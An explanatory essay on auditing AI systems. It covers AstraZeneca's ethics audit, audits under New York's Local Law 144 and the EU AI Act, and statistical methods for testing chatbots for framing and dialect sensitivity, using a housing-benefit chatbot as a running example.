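An auditor depends on the staff of the organisation she audits, who choose which documents she sees, answer her questions, and act on her findings or ignore them. Researchers have followed one company through an ethics audit, interviewed people who work on such audits, and counted the audits that employers published under a New York law. We learn a good deal from these studies about how auditors work, but much less about whether the audited systems improved.

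### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

The drug company AstraZeneca let researchers watch its 2021 ethics audit. Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe 12 months of observation in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each.

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published five principles for its AI: it should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Staff then wrote an online playbook for developers and a compliance document with more concrete commitments. The company also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses of AI. The audit, in the last quarter of 2021, was meant to show managers how far the business had adopted the principles.

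AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and a large professional services firm carried it out. The firm's auditors examined governance across the company and looked more closely at selected projects. For both parts, they relied on documents and interviews, asking open questions such as what evidence would show that a system is fair. They did not review code or datasets, or test any system's outputs. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" one employee said of the focus on assumptions and paperwork.

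Mökander and Floridi defend this approach because it requires less confidential data than a technical audit and can improve systems the company has not built yet. But they accept that it cannot verify how a system affects people over time.

### What proved difficult

AstraZeneca first had to decide what counted as AI. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to routine work. The company settled on a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a standard statistical test used during data analysis.

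The examples helped managers classify their own projects but did not produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects for close review. This seems a serious weakness because a department has an incentive to offer its tidiest project, although Mökander and Floridi do not report that any did.

Standards also varied between business areas, which ran their own AI governance. Research staff, who built many of their own systems, mostly thought of risk to patients, while commercial staff, who mainly used analytics software, thought of financial and contractual risk. If an auditor had asked both groups which systems were "high-risk", their answers would not have been comparable.

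Systems bought from suppliers were even harder to examine. The compliance document called for inclusive training data, but neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully see what data its suppliers had used. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its principles only to the systems it builds itself, managers may outsource risky projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures.

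AstraZeneca needed more than six months to agree on the principles and another year to communicate them across the business. During the audit, some parts of the company still did not know that the compliance document existed. Staff paid more attention to a message when senior executives backed it and when it clearly concerned their daily work.

Nobody found a good way to measure success. The auditors assessed whether teams followed good practice in software development and had safeguards. These measures prompted useful discussions but could not be used to tell whether any system had become fairer or safer. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or three to four people working full-time, even though it involved no technical tests.

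### What changed at AstraZeneca

The clearest changes came before the auditors arrived. The coming audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and business areas developed procedures so they would have something to show the auditors. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit had become too much of a goal in itself.

The effects of the audit itself are harder to establish. The playbook, the review board and the advice service were part of the same programme as the audit, so they do not count as its results. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure effects on the AI systems. They also disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research. The unflattering details in their paper suggest that the company did not dictate the account, but the evidence still covers only one company and comes largely from its own employees.

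### Interviews with 34 people who work on ethics audits

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a broader study based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries about private-sector audits, suggests that several features of the AstraZeneca audit are common. The audits it covers follow the stages of financial auditing, which are typically planning, gathering and testing evidence, and reporting. But they tend to lack measures of success, strong involvement of the people affected, and reporting to outsiders, and the AstraZeneca audit also had an internal audience.

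The interviews also showed that audits concentrate heavily on bias, privacy and explainability, which the study links to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. Laine and colleagues found a similar emphasis on fairness and transparency in academic work, so the neglect of other principles is probably not limited to researchers. Auditors who followed this pattern with the housing chatbot would compare error rates and check how long the city keeps conversations, but they might never ask tenants whether they can get a wrong decision reversed.

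Auditors also described more ordinary obstacles, including too few staff, poor data systems, competing demands from different departments and unclear regulations. Without settled rules, they write their own frameworks and pass on what they learn to clients and regulators. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but they cannot show how common each one is, because they covered only 34 people, many with a professional interest in the field.

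### What New York's Local Law 144 requires

Some organisations are legally required to have their AI systems audited. New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software when the City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is being used.

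The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers that use the same software.

For each group, the auditor reports a disparate impact ratio, which the law calls an impact ratio, using the most successful group as the reference. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. Groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not by age or disability. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

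This law does not treat any result as a failure, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how easily applicants could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched company websites and job listings on LinkedIn and Indeed. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with a published audit (5 per cent) and 13 with a notice to applicants (3 per cent). Eleven had both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in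 New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

An outsider can't tell how many of the 95 per cent of employers missing from the count broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and kept it private to avoid a lawsuit, or sent its notices by email or post. The students may also have missed the page. Only some of these are breaches. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

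This distinction is missing from later papers. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as showing that about 5 per cent of "covered" employers published audits, and so does *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). The 5 per cent is a share of all the employers in the sample, and nobody knows how many of them the law covers. The publication rate among New York employers in general may well be lower, because the sample consisted largely of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, and the researchers drew it from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found.

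Employers have a financial reason not to publish their ratios. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year, and a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost far more.

### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

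This finding and that of Wright and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies counted different things. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of the 386 ratios in their 13 distinct reports exceeded 0.80, and Gerchick and colleagues put the figure at 96 per cent. The reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.80, about 71 per cent of reports that size would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71). A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 96 per cent of its results passed, even if most of its reports showed a possible problem for some group.

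The data behind the ratios were often weak. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the auditor could combine records from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that published the audit. Another 16 per cent used test data. In some cases, auditors produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the results couldn't be used to judge how the tool treats people.

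In 83 per cent of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Such gaps can change the impact ratio, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50 per cent of the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 45 / 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

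With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.80. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. The analysis doesn't show that the tools discriminate, but it means that a published ratio of 0.90 is weak evidence that they don't.

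### How the city enforces the law

New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The students had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said that the department had particular trouble with such cases too.

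Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. The department now has more money and staff, and in November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale advised clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from it in general.

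### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act imposes broader duties than the New York law. It classes uses such as hiring and deciding eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and keep logs. The provider must also make human oversight possible, ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, and monitor the system after it reaches the market. Operators have duties too, and public bodies must assess how their use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

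The postponement to 2 December 2027 applies to all these duties, not only to monitoring. According to Galdón-Clavell, who cites the European Commission, they were due to apply in August 2026, and the EU agreed the new date in a simplification package in May 2026.

Most of these obligations do not require an outside auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes them as mostly self-regulatory, and for most high-risk uses the provider checks its own compliance. If the housing chatbot's city were in the EU, general advice to residents would probably not count as high-risk. The summaries that clerks use to decide claims might count as high-risk, depending on whether they materially influence a clerk's assessment or only help prepare for it.

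### Why legal compliance and an ethics audit can disagree

A legal audit and an ethics audit can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 on time complies with Local Law 144, but it would fail an ethics audit that checks its tool against a promise of equal opportunity. Another employer could break the law by publishing its audit a month late, even if its tool treats every group equally.

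The law's scope creates further differences. If a recruiter gives a score slightly less weight than the interview, Local Law 144 may not apply to the tool, even though applicants lose just as many jobs because of the score. The housing office may have no duties under the AI Act until December 2027, but the city has already promised its residents fairness.

An ethics audit can also miss problems that a legal audit would find. If the city's principles don't mention residents' right to see their data, an auditor who works only from those principles may overlook a breach of data-protection law. The auditor should report the ethical and legal conclusions separately, because a single "compliant" label wouldn't show which standard the system met.

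### Which systems nobody audits

Laws and budgets also determine which systems are never audited. In the Global South, many of these are government systems that assess children's risk, allocate welfare or match job seekers with vacancies. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, often without learning who runs them or whether they are still in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published outside audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, a British government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024.

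Some audits take place but remain secret. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The government presented the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Its developers had tested five possible targets and chosen the one the model could predict best.

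The model's headline figure of 0.94 means that, 94 per cent of the time, it would rank a randomly chosen child who was separated above one who was not. But at the threshold for sending an alert, the model missed 27 per cent of the children who were separated. Separation is also rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. If the system flags the riskiest 5 per cent, then for every 100,000 children it sends 5,000 alerts and identifies about 219 of the 300 who are separated. More than 95 per cent of the alerts concern children who are not separated, though some of these children may still need help.

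Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country, so outsiders can neither check them nor find out whether the government acted on them.

Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana, but was refused access and published its method instead. Court-ordered examinations can be more effective. One in Buenos Aires in 2022 found that officials had used a facial recognition system for fugitives to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

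Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation and publication a condition of funding. Their firm would probably get some of the work, and their count may miss reports in local languages. But the proposal addresses the problem of suppressed findings, because the funder would decide on publication before anyone knew the results.

### Are audits public relations?

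Critics speak of "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to look responsible without changing much. The New York audits lend this charge some support. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Employers might have kept failed audits private, but that would not reassure the public either. In his doctoral thesis, Mökander warns that without established standards, claiming that a system has been audited may do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security.

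A company can want good publicity and still change its practice. AstraZeneca hoped its principles would strengthen its brand, but the prospect of an audit also led business areas to develop procedures they had lacked. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools because of the law, even without enforcement. Another employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. The change is real, but it protects only New York applicants, and only if the human recruiters who replace the tools are fairer than the tools were.

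Eticas also assessed 13 AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and recommended specific fixes, such as removing farmers' identities from a Ugandan coffee dataset before its release. Whether teams make such fixes depends largely on their own commitment, because no regulator or customer rewards them for it.

Audits therefore seem able to change procedures and occasionally to persuade an organisation to drop a tool, but none of these studies shows that people got fairer decisions as a result. Organisations also don't always act on auditors' recommendations. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that a follow-up by the state comptroller's office revealed that New York City had only partly carried out the office's 2023 recommendations on the city's use of AI.

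The risk of audit washing is greatest when the audited organisation controls both what the auditor examines and what the public sees. Medicine had a similar problem, because researchers could choose which results to emphasise after a trial had ended. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 per cent before registration became mandatory to 8 per cent afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed to the fall, but its size suggests that selective reporting can make treatments look much more effective than they are.

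The housing office could adopt a similar rule. Before testing begins, the city would publish the audit questions and criteria and sign a contract that lets the auditor release her report on a fixed date, whatever it contains. Under the contract, the city would also pay her to return six months later and repeat every test the chatbot failed.

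## Controlled experiments on systems whose answers change with wording

In a controlled experiment, the auditor writes the inputs herself, so she can isolate causes that she couldn't identify from operational records. The design comes from hiring experiments in which researchers send employers matched job applications that differ in one feature. If one version gets more replies, that feature is the likely reason. To test a chatbot the same way, an auditor changes only one feature of a question, sends both versions several times and compares the replies.

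### Changing one feature at a time

It is hard to change one feature and hold the rest fixed. In hiring experiments, a name meant to signal race may also signal social class, and an employer could be reacting to either. Text has more of these hidden differences. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports them in a collection of paired tweets that earlier researchers had used to test language models for prejudice against African American English. Crowdworkers had rewritten each tweet in standard English, following instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. Some also removed swear words they should have kept, and in over 10 per cent of pairs the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. If a model responds more harshly to the original, the cause may be the swearing rather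 than the dialect.

The auditor also has to decide in advance whether the answer should change. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) distinguishes invariance requirements, under which the output should stay the same, from dependence requirements, under which it should change. The housing-benefit chatbot needs both kinds of test, because a chatbot that told everybody "You may qualify, please contact the office" would pass every invariance test without helping anyone. The advice should stay the same when the auditor rewrites a question in non-standard English, but it should change when she moves the household's income from just below the limit to just above it.

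### How negation changes models' verdicts

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) used matched inputs to test whether a model's moral verdict depends on how the question is phrased. The study covered 16 language models: eight from American companies, four Chinese models, and four small models (one to four billion parameters) that anyone can download. The models judged 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob.

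Each dilemma came with a proposal in one of four wordings, called framings, and the model had to answer "agree" or "disagree". Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers for every combination of model, dilemma and framing, or 26,880 in all, and discarded the malformed ones.

They then put the answers on a common scale. Agreeing that the man should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. If the wording doesn't affect a model's judgment, its endorsement rate should be the same under both framings. The table shows the rates across all 14 dilemmas, with the repairman's case as the example.

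| Framing | Proposal | Small open models | American commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Negated | He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Affirmative, with goal | He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Negated, with goal | He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

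Only the first two framings isolate negation. The other two also mention the goal and add a condition, so the jump from 24 to 100 per cent in the small models has more than one possible cause.

The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the highest endorsement rate under any framing minus the lowest:

NSI = max(*P*) − min(*P*)

*P* is the endorsement rate under each framing. A model with rates of 20, 50, 30 and 60 per cent has an NSI of 0.40. An index of 0 means the framing makes no difference, and 1 means the verdict reverses completely.

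Chance alone pushes the index above zero, because it is calculated from the highest and lowest rates. If a model had a 50% chance of endorsing an action under every framing, four samples of 30 answers would still produce an average index of about 0.19. Elkins and Chun therefore simulated models whose answers don't depend on framing, and all 16 real models scored higher than chance would explain. Their scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small models. The commercial models varied widely, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71.

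The framing also affected how often models agreed with each other. Two models gave the same verdict, whether for or against the proposal, 73 per cent of the time under the affirmative framing and 59 per cent under the negated one. The paper's abstract presents this fall as evidence about commercial models, but the results section describes pairs of models in general.

Random sampling does not explain the instability. When the researchers made seven of the models always choose the most likely answer, the index rose. Reasoning before answering seems to help, as Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without it and 0.20 with it. Elkins and Chun's larger companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), tested 23 models on the same dilemmas and prompted them to think before deciding, but the average index was still 0.52. The audit is a useful check, but the same two researchers ran it and used only agree-or-disagree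 scoring, so it shares the weaknesses of that scoring.

### Why agree-or-disagree scoring overstated the effect

The small models agreed with 24 per cent of the "should" proposals and 23 per cent of the "should not" proposals, so they mostly answered "disagree" to both. Their apparent support for robbery rises from 24 to 77 per cent only because disagreeing with "should not" is counted as support. Rejecting both proposals is incoherent, but it is a different fault from approving of the action. Disagreeing with "should not" can also mean that the action is permissible without being required.

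Two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the models' written reasons, to find out how often the simple scoring was wrong. They sorted the responses into five groups: supporting the action, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, uncertain, and refusing to judge. The simple scoring had counted 102 responses as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of these, or 38 per cent, were not. In 25 of the 39, the model's reasons opposed the action. For example, a model might disagree that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. The reasons contradicted the stated decision in 13 per cent of the whole sample and in 32 per cent of responses from the small models.

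With every model weighted equally, the simple scoring gives endorsement rates of roughly 28 per cent under the affirmative framing, 42 per cent under the negated one and 65 per cent under the negated one with a goal. The corrected estimates, based on human coding, are 34, 26 and 42 per cent. With the correction, the swing is much smaller, and plain negation lowers endorsement instead of raising it. The corrected estimates are rough, especially for the affirmative framing, because the researchers deliberately coded more responses to the negated ones. The instability seems real, but the figure of 100 per cent is an upper limit produced by a crude scoring method.

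Elkins and Chun also tried replacing the annotators with another language model, GPT-4o mini. It matched the human labels 81 per cent of the time but never labelled a response as uncertain or as a refusal. An auditor of the housing chatbot could easily make the same mistake, because many replies will be neither right nor wrong, such as "It depends on your tenancy, please ask the office". She needs a separate category for these. If grading is automated, people should check a sample within each category, since overall accuracy can be high even when the grader fails on a rare category.

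### What the negation study leaves open about real users

No member of the public took part in the study. The models judged dilemmas about third parties in sentences that people would rarely write, and had to choose between two answers before giving reasons. In ordinary use, a person can ask a follow-up question and a chatbot can say that it is unsure. The study therefore does not show how often people receive contradictory advice or act on it. It also did not test whether a chatbot follows an instruction such as "Do not give legal advice", which Elkins and Chun say would need separate research.

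The dilemmas also had no agreed answer, whereas the council's rules settle most of the questions the housing chatbot handles. Negation might cause less trouble for the chatbot, or just as much. One reason for concern is that the study's average index was 0.65 for financial dilemmas and 0.36 for medical ones, but each average covers only two dilemmas. The commercial models it tested also have newer successors.

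An auditor should test negation with questions from the system's own subject. She could ask "Do I have to report my partner's wages?" and "Is it right that I don't have to report my partner's wages?" If the rules require the report, a correct reply to the first begins with yes and a correct reply to the second with no, so she should grade the advice rather than the first word. Elkins and Chun recommend repeated samples, confidence intervals and a new test after every model update. They also suggest that an index of 0.50 should trigger human confirmation of every judgement, but warn that nobody has validated this threshold. For a benefit office, the share of residents who get wrong advice is a more useful criterion.

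### A dialect audit of a shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues audited a product that people were already using. In their five-step framework, the auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends them, and compares the quality of the replies. A good reply is one that gives users what they need from that chatbot. For example, a shopping assistant should answer a direct question, while a tutoring chatbot may be right to withhold the solution.

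The researchers tried the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, through the ordinary mobile app. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, turned each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also kept the standard version, and made every version progressively less formal by removing capital letters, removing punctuation and adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. Rufus consistently gave the same reply to a repeated question, so they sent each prompt only once.

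Rufus gave incorrect replies significantly more often to African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard English. Typing errors made its replies worse, particularly in combination with a dialect. Much of the problem came from omitting the verb "to be", which is common in African American and Singaporean English, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6 per cent). When otherwise identical questions omitted it, Rufus failed on 25 of 36 (69 per cent), searching for other products instead of answering.

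This result is more useful to a developer than an average gap between dialects because it points to a specific fix. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are less certain because the 144 prompts are variations on a few original questions.

The audit provides only indirect evidence about people who speak these dialects, because a program applied the grammar to the prompts and real speakers may write differently to a chatbot. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the standard ones, while some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers had to generate them again. Harvey and colleagues consider questions written by actual speakers the best material. They advise against asking a language model to imitate a dialect, because such models exaggerate its features.

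The housing chatbot also searches documents before it answers, so it could fail in the same way. A question like "My rent too high can I get help" might lead it to guidance on rent increases instead of the rules on benefits. If the auditor finds such a pattern, she should check which passages the search returned. The city may be able to fix a search problem itself, without waiting for a new model.

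### Finding dependencies that nobody thought to test

Matched questions can only test features that the auditor thinks of. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a way to search for others. The method replaces each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt in turn with one that is close in meaning or use, and collects many answers to the original prompt and to each altered one. Answers to the same prompt vary somewhat by chance, so the method measures how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the new answers. If the second similarity is clearly lower, the model's answers depend on that token.

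In one of the paper's examples, the answers to a request for legal advice depended heavily on a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method can show that a word affects the answers, but not whether it should. For example, the number of children should matter a great deal in a housing question, so someone who knows the benefit rules has to interpret the results. The paper illustrates the method and includes technical checks, but does not compare its results with known faults. The method also needs many answers per word, and failing to detect an effect in a small sample does not prove that the model is stable.

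An auditor with access to a model's internals can test a concept without putting it into words. Cyberey and colleagues do this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as feminine as opposed to masculine language. The auditor removes explicit references to gender from a loan application, pushes the model's internal state along that direction, and measures how the predicted credit risk changes.

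In 1,000 loan profiles, changing the stated gender altered Llama 3.1's average prediction of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point. Steering gave a sensitivity score of about 5 points, with men rated as worse risks. The scales differ slightly because the first compares two groups, while the second estimates the effect of moving from a neutral state to one extreme. The researchers therefore checked the result with ordinary prompts that used first names instead of stating a gender. Names given only to boys or only to girls produced a gap of 4.3 points. Including all names that were at least 90 per cent male or female reduced the gap to 1.3 points. The prompts confirmed the hidden dependence on gender, but revealed most of it only with the most strongly gendered names.

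Another result is less secure. In a simulated criminal trial, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English more often than others, by under 3 points. Steering the model towards the concept of Black identity gave a score of almost 20, but a second steering vector, derived from different texts, gave only 4.6. The method also assumes that a single direction can represent a concept as complicated as race. An auditor should treat such a score as a lead and look for prompts that confirm it, as the researchers did with names. For the housing chatbot, she would first need the software company's permission to examine the model.

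### Counting questions instead of answers

Auditors must repeat each question because replies vary, but repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the auditor of the housing chatbot writes 200 eligibility questions, each in standard and non-standard English, and sends each version five times. Benefit specialists mark 940 of the 1,000 replies to the standard versions as correct (94 per cent) and 870 of the 1,000 replies to the non-standard versions (87 per cent). The gap is 7 percentage points, which exceeds the 3 allowed under the fairness criterion.

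If she treats all the replies as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 4.4 to 9.6 points. The whole range lies above 3 points, so the chatbot appears to have failed.

But five replies to one question are not independent. If the model handles the rules on lodgers badly, it will probably get a question about lodgers wrong most of the time, and the fifth wrong answer adds little information to the first four. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a sample from the much larger set that users could have asked. The auditor wants to know about that larger set, and her 1,000 replies cover only 200 questions from it.

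She should therefore calculate one difference per question. If the chatbot answers the standard version correctly five times out of five and the non-standard version twice, the difference for that question is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The average of the 200 differences is still 7 points. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.35. The standard error is then

0.35 / √200 ≈ 0.025

and the interval runs from about 2 to 12 points. It includes 3, so the auditor has not established a breach of the criterion. She has not shown that the chatbot meets it either. Under the cautious rule that she and the city agreed on, the result is inconclusive.

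Some questions are hard in any wording, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise that remains in a test into variation between a model's answers to the same question and variation from the choice of questions.

More repeats reduce only the chance variation between replies, which in the housing example accounts for at most 28 per cent of the variance in the per-question differences. Even with unlimited repeats, the interval would narrow at best to about 2.9 to 11.1 points and would still include 3. With about 300 questions instead of 200, and the same average and standard deviation, the lower end of the interval would just exceed 3. The auditor would do better to spend her budget on new questions, and to add somewhat more than 100 because the next sample may vary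 more.

Statisticians call the mistake of counting repeats as independent evidence pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for its effect on the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of repeats per question, and ρ measures how closely the repeats resemble each other, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. The design effect in the housing example is about 3.6, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.65. The 1,000 replies per version therefore carry about as much information on the gap as 280 independent ones.

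Paraphrases cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of each question in two of its three sets and counts each group of six as one unit. It cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage and found it was three times as large as the usual method gave. If the auditor's 200 questions described only 40 different households, she would have to analyse them by household.

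Kaplan also compares a model with itself before comparing it with anything else. The auditor could send the standard questions in two rounds and have the specialists grade both without knowing which round is which. The gap between the rounds should be close to zero. If it is 4 points, the graders may be inconsistent or someone may have changed the chatbot during the test, and she should find out why before interpreting a 7-point gap in the main comparison.

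The auditor can report that the chatbot is not reliable enough for residents who write in non-standard English, although she cannot yet say that the gap between the groups exceeds the fairness limit. The city's reliability criterion is 95 per cent correct answers, and the chatbot scored 87 per cent on the non-standard versions. Even if all five replies to each question were always identical, so that the repeats added no information, the interval for that score would run from about 82 to 92 per cent, still below the criterion.

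### How much a test without failures can show

Some failures, such as telling an eligible resident to withdraw a claim, are so serious that the auditor hopes to see none. Suppose she runs 300 independent trials, representative of real conversations, and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Her result is therefore compatible with a rate just under 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, it could be giving about 1,000 harmful replies a month.

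Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If nobody in a sample of *n* people suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. An auditor should ask how thoroughly the graders looked for failures, because 300 trials without a recorded failure are weak evidence if the graders could not recognise one.

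Under the rule, the auditor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the limit for a subgroup depends on the size of that subgroup. If only 40 of the 300 trials were in Somali, the failure rate for Somali speakers could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

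Sixty questions sent five times each are not 300 independent trials. If the repeats always agree, the limit is 3/60, or 5 per cent. If the auditor wrote the questions herself and left out the confusing ones that residents send, the limit does not apply to the chatbot's real failure rate. For very rare failures, testing the safeguard directly is more practical, for example by checking that the chatbot transfers to a clerk anyone who mentions withdrawing a claim.

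### Building a prompt set

An auditor should build two collections of prompts, one for estimating how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use and one for finding failures that could ruin someone's life, even if they are rare. A single collection would not serve either aim well.

For the first, she draws a random sample from real conversations, which the city keeps in full for 90 days. Staff remove names and addresses before she samples. She should draw whole conversations, because sampling individual messages would give too much weight to residents who write many. She keeps the spelling mistakes, fragments and irrelevant details, and includes any earlier messages that a reply depends on. Benefit specialists then write down the correct answer for each case before they see the chatbot's reply.

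If she can't access the logs, she can recruit residents to write questions about their own situations. Harvey and colleagues' next choice is the questions that a chatbot's owner suggests to users. The chatbot should certainly handle those, but they tend to be tidier than real ones. Even complete logs omit people who never tried the chatbot, so she could ask tenants' advisers what questions their clients bring them.

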